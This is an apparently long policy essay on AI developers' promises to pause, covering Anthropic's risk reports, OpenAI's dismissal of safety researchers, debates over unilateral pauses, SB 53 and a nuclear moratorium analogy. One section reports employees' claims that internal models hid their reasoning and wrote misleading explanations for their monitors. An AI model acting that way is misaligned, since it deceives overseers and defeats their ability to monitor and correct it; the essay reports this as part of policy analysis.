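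The public knows about those doubts only because Anthropic gave METR the private report and let it publish its criticism. Anthropic still controlled much of what outsiders could see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate and lighter review of that section of the August report, Anthropic had the right to block publication altogether but removed nothing.

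In the August report, Anthropic also admitted a failure that it could probably have kept to itself. One of the classifiers, or automatic filters, that it relies on to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) connects this to the company's decision to revise its earlier assessment of that risk. A company can evidently fall short of its own safeguards for most of a year without intending to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least this bad and was surprised that Anthropic chose to disclose them all. He was sceptical of the risk reports at first, but changed his mind because the company was disclosing so much voluntarily.

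### The dismissals at OpenAI

When a company holds the evidence internally, outsiders depend on employees willing to talk about it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

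Korbak recalled being told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to ensure that advanced AI can be monitored. According to a letter from the three researchers to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers urged the company to keep its promises to admit outside evaluators and to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models.

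Nobody outside the dispute can tell which account is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about confidential information even if the researchers were acting for safety reasons. But the practical effect may be the same either way. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, staff are now less likely to reveal a broken promise, and disclosure by staff is one of the few ways a company faces consequences for breaking one. Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, but it contains no comparable commitment about sharing confidential information with evaluators.

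### Doubts about unreleased models

In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

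OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees. They also did not accuse either company of breaking a specific promise. A careful company should keep a dangerous model off the market, but the promise both companies made in Seoul covers developing models as well as deploying them. If the employees who think the models cannot be controlled are right, the companies may be close to the point at which they agreed to stop, though each company decides for itself whether it has reached that point.

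### Promises that cost something

Companies have sometimes accepted real burdens for safety. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the stricter protections that its scaling policy required for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it developed new filters to do so. This is a fairly good example of a safety promise changing what a company did, although Anthropic described the costs as reasonable and a later gap in a classifier showed that the protection was imperfect. Anthropic also gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its internal data, knowing that the findings might be unwelcome.

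OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is the closest a company has come to keeping a promise to stop, since the "critical" level in its own risk rules was one reason for it. But the company had also just had a serious accident and might have slowed down anyway.

The other delays of 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic would give up some speed, but they are weaker evidence that the companies would keep a promise. Each company paused at about the time it decided to, so neither was keeping a promise made before it knew what it would have to give up. A better test would be a commitment that a company made in advance and later regretted. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could become such a test if a rival releases a stronger model during that time.

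Companies have a mixed record on minor duties. Leading companies did most of what they had promised the White House, at least on paper, while companies further from the frontier did much less. Eight of the Seoul signatories did not meet even their commitment to publish a framework. There are only a few cases involving promises to stop, and in none did a company clearly give up a competitive position because an earlier promise required it. Anthropic's old pledge is the most informative case because the company took it seriously, kept it for more than two years, and removed it when it expected the pledge to become more burdensome.

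These promises are best compared with laws as they work in practice. Companies sometimes break laws, regulators do not always enforce them, and governments can weaken or repeal them. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed mandatory requirements on developers, but nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies worked better. Some of the new laws also borrow from company promises. California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which does not help much if the frameworks are as vague as those that Stelling and colleagues scored.

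Still, a company cannot cancel a law by itself. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its pledge to pause. If a law had required the same pause, Anthropic would have had to persuade legislators to change it or risk a penalty for breaking it. The law could also have applied to its American rivals, which would have removed part of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pledge.

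## Whether one company should stop on its own

If no law covers its rivals, a company whose leaders fear what they are building has to decide whether to stop while the others continue. Two essays from autumn 2026 give opposite answers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Against SURA* that careful companies should keep going unless others agree to stop with them. Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can stop alone without doing the damage Alexander fears, provided it is willing to start again.

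### Alexander's case for keeping the lead

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander coined the name for a set of views that he thought had become the consensus in the online communities where people argue about AI risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, which has three parts:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
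- Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others to keep racing.

Alexander complains that people who hold these views have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He wants a global pause himself and thinks people should work for one, but he expects the effort to fail, so he also wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and one of the plan's critics, breaks it into four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

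1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over the companies that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one such company by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

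A company can use its lead to pause only once. If it stops today, its researchers will spend the pause on models much weaker than the ones people fear, while rivals catch up. When dangerous AI is close, the company will no longer be able to pause without falling behind. Stopping alone now therefore uses up the time reserved for alignment work under the fallback plan. Bostrom's advice to advance quickly and pause briefly near the end follows a similar logic.

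Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander with an economic argument. Safety takes money and time, for example when a company monitors its training more closely or delays a risky step. A company can do this only if it has a lead and some power over prices. Decker writes that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which strengthens the case for saving the lead for later. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promised that the views were independent.

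Alexander's argument depends heavily on how likely the fallback is to work. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with it and 50% under the fallback. The overall chance of survival is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%,

and more than two-thirds of it comes from the fallback. Now suppose careful companies stop on their own. This raises the chance of a global pause to 25% but makes the fallback a fifth less likely to succeed, so that it offers 40% instead of 50%. Overall survival falls to 52.5%, and Alexander is right. For someone who gives the fallback only a 10% chance, the same two changes raise overall survival from 26% to 28.5%. The numbers are made up, but they show how two people could agree about everything a lone stop would do and still disagree about whether to recommend it.

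Alexander accepts that SURA could make sense for people who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race. He lists three other beliefs that could support it: that racing is wrong whatever its consequences, that it uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz finds some merit in all four. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best but is unlikely, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the two plans conflict less than Alexander suggests, because most of the disputed actions, including reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out, help both. Coxon's resignation, for instance, drew attention to the danger, and a better-informed government could be useful under either plan.

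### Problems with saving the lead for later

The fallback requires a company to recognise the last safe moment. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the ability to restrain development and the ability to judge its danger as separate requirements for building AI safely, and the fallback needs both at once. Anthropic has already found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company may not get another chance if it stops too late, though stopping too early wastes part of its lead.

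Racing to gain a lead also shortens the time available for alignment research. Suppose racing brings dangerous AI forward by a year and gives the leading company three months to spend on alignment. Researchers lose nine months overall. They might still be better off if they learn more in three months with very capable models than in a year with weaker ones, and Alexander's argument depends on that being true.

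Vitalik also has a moral objection. He grants that the fallback makes sense to the people who adopt it, but he thinks it is equivalent to openly nationalist calls to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that the bad side does not get there first. If every company that trusts itself follows this rule, every company races. In earlier writing, Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons", methods such as logical argument that work better for people who are right. Vitalik borrows this idea to argue that racing works equally well for people who are wrong.

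Alexander replied that he favours win-win bargaining too, in a response that *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that these companies may fail to agree, but if bargaining fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender. Similarly, he would not argue that Ukraine should stop fighting because war is evil, or that a country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

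Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. In one of his own, a country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, and another country starts doing the same to stop it. A government that disrupted the first programme would be unlikely to reward the second. Pace's last example is an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than its competitors'.

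The analogies differ in what happens if the careful side wins. Ukraine's victory would not endanger Ukraine, but a careful company could win the race and still lose control of its AI. The fallback is therefore worth protecting only if a more careful winner would substantially lower the danger. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether it would.

### Irving's limited pause

Irving calls the proposal Alexander criticizes a strawman and writes that Alexander admits this deep into his post. In Irving's version, a company announces publicly that it has stopped capabilities research. It can stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments aimed at better capabilities. The company defines the pause to suit its existing teams and projects, so it can begin without negotiating a definition. It offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen that definition over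 time and make it more compatible with what they do.

Two other features of the pause address Alexander's objection. The company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. During the pause, it moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, so it can keep earning money and its researchers do not have to look for work at a less careful rival. The company loses some of its lead, but it can still attempt the fallback.

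Irving's plan also answers an older objection. *AI pause will likely backfire* asks supporters of a stopgap pause whether it would be worse than no pause if it never became global. Under Irving's plan, the pause would end if no one else joined it.

A pause may be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on self-reinforcing investment, so a pause would probably frighten investors and cause a long slump. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that development would fail to restart. She compares the worry to that of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. Such a slump is a risk mainly if a pause spreads across the industry. If only one company pauses, investors can move their money to its rivals, which keeps the industry going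 but could make it expensive for that company to return.

Under Irving's plan, a company can start quickly because it writes its own definition of a pause, but rivals then have to work out what it has stopped. If Anthropic halted its large training runs but continued small experiments, OpenAI might reasonably doubt that this counted as a pause.

The same difficulty affects the conditional pause, which Alexander prefers. In principle, a conditional pause should be easier to obtain than an unconditional one, because any company willing to stop regardless of its rivals should also be willing to stop when they do, and some companies would stop only on that condition. Irving thinks it isn't easier in practice. A company that makes a conditional promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and he doesn't think companies tend to do that.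 A company's decision to stop its own training is simpler because it knows what it has stopped.

Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. One halts pretraining but continues reinforcement learning, and another announces a halt without letting evaluators in. The third has to decide whether its condition has been met, and its commercial staff have an incentive to argue that it has not. All three could keep training while honestly saying that they are willing to stop. A conditional promise therefore needs an agreed definition of a pause and someone the companies trust to check that it is met.

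### The choice between two companies

The disagreement is easier to state precisely as a game in which two companies each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A company that pauses alone gets 0, and the score of a company that races alone depends on whether it fears disaster.

| First company's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
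| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, without fearing disaster | 5 | 1 |
| Race, fearing disaster | 3 | 1 |

If a lone racer gets 5, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1, although both would get 4 if they both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin described. A promise to pause does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. A penalty of more than 1 point for breaking the agreement would solve it, because a company that raced alone would then get less than 4.

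The choice changes if a lone racer gets only 3 because it too might build something it cannot control. A company still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to pause if its rival pauses, so both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. A mutual pause would hold without penalties, because a company would lose a point by leaving it.

The companies do need confidence in each other. Let *p* be the first company's estimate of the chance that its rival will pause. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth

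3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.

Pausing is better when *p*, the company's confidence that others will pause too, is above one half, so credible assurance is enough even if it is incomplete. A company that fears disaster less needs more assurance. If it values racing alone at 3.5 points, *p* has to exceed two-thirds, and at 4 or more no amount of confidence makes pausing the better choice.

Alexander seems to assume both versions of the game. His second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, makes sense if those companies fear disaster and would all keep to the pause. But he expects less careful companies to race whatever the others do, as they would in the version where a lone racer gets 5. A careful company that stops alone then gets 0 while the less careful ones keep racing.

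Irving does not need to know in advance which version is right. In the table, a company decides once, without seeing what its rival does, while his pause lets it go first, watch the rival and change its mind. Suppose both companies are racing and one pauses for a tenth of the time that matters. If the rival does not follow, the company that paused resumes and ends up with 0.9 points instead of 1. If the rival joins promptly, the company that paused gets 4. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance that the rival follows is more than about 3%. For a permanent stop, which leaves the company with 0 points if the rival does not follow, the chance has to be above 25%.

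A fearless rival that keeps racing gets 5 for a tenth of the time and 1 for the rest, an average of 1.4, compared with 4 for joining the pause. So even a company in a prisoner's dilemma can have a reason to follow, as long as it believes that the first company really will resume.

A trial pause fails if the rival can win the race during it. The rival would then keep its 5 points for good, and the first company would resume too late. The trial therefore has to be short compared with the pausing company's lead. A fearless rival could also join the pause in public and keep training in secret, so the pause needs inspection to last.

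People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it would put 0 in the table for every outcome except a mutual pause. By those values, a company gives up nothing by stopping first. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this position, and see almost no value in a careful company keeping its lead.

### What the rivals seem to believe

There is fairly good evidence that American companies fear disaster. Smith quoted Hubinger as writing that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and the heads of the main companies have all called for a slower pace. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of rival companies agreed that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies that would pause together but do not yet trust each other would be likely to say this, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma could say it too, because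 they would also prefer a mutual pause to a race. The statements are therefore better evidence that employees fear the race than evidence of what an executive would do with a sudden chance to win it.

John Schulman signed the statement partly because it could create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that each company knows the others are worried, knows that they know it is worried, and so on. In the version of the game where companies fear disaster, this can determine whether they race or pause. Without it, OpenAI might be willing to pause but still race because it thinks Anthropic expects it to race and will therefore race too.

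Chinese developers' intentions are harder to judge. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that on 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with aims that people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. According to Matt Sheehan, no Chinese outlet with so much authority had used stronger words about existential risk. But the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may treat it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AI that matches people across most tasks, but not in superintelligence. A company with those beliefs could expect large gains from racing alone and see little danger in it.

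The game also wrongly assumes that everyone likes a mutual pause. For example, wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. An executive who feared that a pause would become permanent might score a mutual pause well below 4. Reassurance about what rivals would do could not persuade that executive to stop, though a fixed end date might.

On this evidence, assurance has a reasonable chance of working among the leading American companies, but it is much less certain to work between them and China. That supports Alexander's second choice, a pause among careful companies, and Irving's proposal that one of them go first.

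### How much lead there is to lose

Both arguments depend on the size of the company's lead, which depends on which rival it is worried about. CA23 interprets Anthropic's conduct as a version of the fallback. In this critic's interpretation, which is not Anthropic's stated plan, the company races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, uses its lead for alignment research, and then gambles that its AI can take some decisive action to end the danger from everyone else's. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month.

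If that is correct, the company has little lead to save. A month of intense work on very capable models might be useful, but even Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and the AI Futures Project thinks the work will take many years. One company's fallback cannot provide that much time. The short lead also makes Irving's trial riskier, because a pause of more than a few weeks could leave the company behind an American rival.

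The American lead over China is longer. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could slow down for about a month without losing it, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to coordinate at first. Figures in a reply by StanislavKrym suggest a lead of roughly six months. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the American model GPT-5.5 Pro first passed that score on 23 April. The comparison covers only released models, so it can miss stronger ones that companies in either country keep for internal use.

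A general slowdown in the United States would probably shrink that lead by less than the length of the slowdown because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, it would slow Chinese companies too. They would have weaker American models whose answers they could use to train their own, a technique called distillation, and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. If a six-week American pause slowed Chinese progress by a third, the American lead would shrink by four weeks. Chinese companies would slow down much less if only one American company paused, because they could still learn from the others.

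On these figures, a pause by several companies looks better than one company stopping alone or planning to stop alone as a fallback. Three companies that stopped together could use part of a six-month lead, while one that waits until the end may have only weeks. But the agreement would have to cover any American company close enough to overtake them. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused without xAI and Meta, their pause would last only until one of those two caught up.

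Lifland proposes an American pause, which is something like Irving's plan applied to a whole country. The country has more room for such a trial than any one company because its lead is longer.

### Short delays as signals

Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) that the frontier already looked "sort of paused". Siegler compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down after accidents of their own. Their pauses show that rivals can hold back at about the same time without a treaty, but are poor evidence that one company will slow down because another has.

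A signal is more convincing when it requires a sacrifice that an insincere company would not make. By that standard, Anthropic's two November measures differ a good deal. Lifland estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which is at most a tenth of a one-month lead. A rival that cares nothing about safety could give up that little too, so the delay is weak evidence of how far Anthropic would go.

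The 14-day waiting period could set Anthropic back much more. If it delayed the full automation of AI research by two weeks, as the AI Futures Project estimated, and no rival copied it, it could use up half of a one-month lead. That makes it the stronger signal of the two, but Anthropic will also be under more pressure to drop it.

Rivals also have to judge why a company is slowing down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks in its headline whether the September calls were "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". A company might delay a model because it needs the computing power for something else, and a competitor that suspects this has no reason to follow.

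The pause Irving describes would use the pretraining delay to invite rivals to stop, and would make a longer pause depend on their answer. Neither of Anthropic's measures quite does this, but Anthropic could still do it before the six weeks end in January. It could tell OpenAI and Google which work it would keep on hold, what they would have to stop in return, and who would check. If they refused, Anthropic would lose a few days of progress but learn something about its rivals that it could not learn from their public statements.

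## Whether partial steps lead to binding rules or replace them

A slowdown of a few days does little for safety directly, but it could matter a great deal if it made a law or treaty more likely. The stepping-stone hypothesis is that it would. Evaluators who learn to check a voluntary promise could later check a legal limit. Companies that already follow a rule have less reason to fight it in Congress, and politicians can copy a working practice more easily than invent one.

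The replacement hypothesis is that partial steps reduce the pressure that would have produced binding limits. A politician who wants to avoid a fight with the industry can point to a voluntary accord, and a worried voter may conclude that the companies are handling the problem. A weak law can also block a stronger one. Partial steps could both help bring about binding rules and reduce the pressure for them, so the dispute is about which effect is larger.

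### Anthropic's June report and its critics

Much of the argument over whether partial steps replace binding rules concerns *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". The campaign group ControlAI objected the following week in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. That title was accurate, because Anthropic had written only that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause.

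ControlAI thinks the vagueness was deliberate. It says AI companies discuss risks and benefits in general terms so that worried employees and politicians hear concern and investors hear that development will speed up, without the companies committing to anything. A few days later, OpenAI published a similar post, with a hedged passage about international coordination and a plain statement that it meant to build an automated AI researcher. ControlAI also pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied in 2025 to override state AI rules, then endorsed legislation in Illinois in 2026, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability. The group compared these methods to the tobacco industry's and advised campaigners not to count vague statements as wins.

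The tobacco comparison is weak in one respect. Tobacco companies spent decades obscuring the harm their products did, whereas AI executives have done a lot to publicise the danger of theirs.

Anthropic's text is also more specific than the phrases ControlAI quoted. Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. If ways to verify a pause existed, Anthropic "expected" that it would slow down or pause as long as other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It promised to research those methods and to talk with policymakers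 and other companies.

This position is reasoned, but it does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The promise depends on verification systems that nobody has built, and Anthropic did not propose what would trigger a slowdown or who would judge whether the trigger had been met. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, described a more modest aim, which was to "socialize the concept" of self-improving AI and reach lawmakers before they started hearing about it from everyone else.

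Several commenters thought ControlAI's post was unfair. ControlAI had reported Clark's statement in a CNN interview that Anthropic would keep building powerful technology. One commenter pointed out that Clark went on to say he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that companies might one day want to take their foot off the gas. Another argued that wanting the option to pause later is a clear position, distinct from wanting a pause now. Somebody who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions could support the option and still think an immediate pause would be a terrible mistake. A third thought uncertainty and competition were enough to explain the lack of firm commitments. Others wanted to see whether the companies would act.

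ControlAI's prediction that the companies would change little was too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some training since then. But accidents prompted the summer's pauses, and Amodei still rejects a general pause. There is also little sign that the June report reduced the pressure for binding limits, since that pressure grew over the next four months. Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face would probably have increased it whatever Anthropic had written, so the growth is weak evidence about the report's own effect.

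### From company policies to California's SB 53

The best example of a voluntary promise that became law is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already published safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

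This is roughly the path Hubinger described in 2023, in which governments turn company policies into rules. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), which mainly require companies to be open about what they are doing. He thought it was now time for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic had helped to pass weak laws and was now asking for stronger ones, as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts.

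SB 53 can also support the replacement hypothesis. A year before he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework requires and weaken it later, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. The largest fine for one violation is also small, about a millionth of the almost $1 trillion at which Fortune valued Anthropic in June.

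Without SB 53, California might have passed a stronger law or none at all. The veto suggests that no law was the more likely alternative in 2025, though the politics had changed a great deal by late 2026.

The White House accord could follow the same path, because its text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If Congress copied the accord into law, the controls would become compulsory, but companies could still develop AI as fast as they liked.

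### The leaked bill

A federal law could extend the best state rules to the whole country, or it could stop states from making better ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, studied the history of federal laws that preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. It found that Congress does not usually override state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, and that it is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. The best time for Congress to act seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are well established.

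By that account, state laws can lead to a federal law because companies dislike following many different ones. But in return, the companies will probably want the federal law to preempt the state laws. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal fits this pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the contents of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 and then preempt the states. The proposal would also strengthen the federal centre that tests frontier models and have it measure recursive self-improvement.

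The terms of such a bargain can make an otherwise good law harmful. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, considered the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

In October, Anthropic became the target of the same complaint. On the 16th, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and preempt state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker for several reasons:

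- Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audits.
- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
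- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it would probably make court orders restricting a frontier model harder to get than they are now. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

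The draft is the strongest evidence for the replacement hypothesis. It would have replaced state laws that legislators can strengthen every year with a federal law that is hard to change, at a time when Anthropic's leaders expected AI to advance very quickly. But the draft never became law, and the reaction shows that it did not satisfy safety advocates. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. By 20 October Anthropic had agreed to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

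Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's existing policy proposals as a bill. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. This explanation did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for, even if it would ideally like more. Whatever Anthropic intended, it publicly called for a slower pace in the same autumn that it offered Congress a bill that did not provide for one.

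### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Amodei proposed that a federal law should have at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess each new frontier model for alignment, monitoring and security risks, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
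3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them, as Anthropic already does.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The waiting period becomes law, at 60 to 90 days to begin with.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities.

These principles answer some of the objections to the October draft. Evaluators would need a licence, and an agency could tighten the speed limit without going back to Congress. This would make the law less likely to lock in a weak rule.

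Amodei also changed the company's emphasis on preemption. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He had publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI while passing no federal rules. He also wants to preserve tort liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even for companies that comply with the new law. The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, and the effect on SB 53 would depend on the text of the bill.

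Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on preemption and liability. For frontier AI, he would let a federal law override state rules only on the specific points it covers. He is more open to preemption on everyday matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Anthropic's October draft did nearly the opposite, since it preempted state laws on frontier AI and left state child safety laws in place.

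The AI Futures Project supports most of the five principles, though it prefers a compute cap to the fifth. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice, which is the stepping-stone hypothesis on a small scale. Anthropic's experience with the wait could help legislators write the legal version.

A federal law is more likely than it was a year ago, though still uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want a bill on AI. The White House may resist. Amodei's proposals also met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Even if Congress adopted all five of Amodei's principles, they would bind only developers subject to American law. People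 who think safety requires an international agreement would still have to secure a treaty after that law passed.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments have gone from a voluntary pause to a treaty before, on nuclear testing. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public fear of fallout grew over the next few years. In August 1958 a conference of experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests. Negotiations on a ban opened in Geneva that October, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing without signing an agreement to do so.

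The moratorium lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. That October, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history.

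The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect. The two sides could not agree on inspections because the Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

The moratorium probably helped produce the treaty, because the accompanying talks gave negotiators years of work on detection and draft terms to build on. But it had collapsed almost two years before the treaty was signed, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both governments a strong new reason to reach an agreement. The treaty may have taken the place of a full ban. It dealt with fallout, the harm that worried the public most, and governments went on testing underground. Well over half of all nuclear tests have taken place since 1963. A treaty banning all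 tests did not open for signature until 1996 and still has not come into force.

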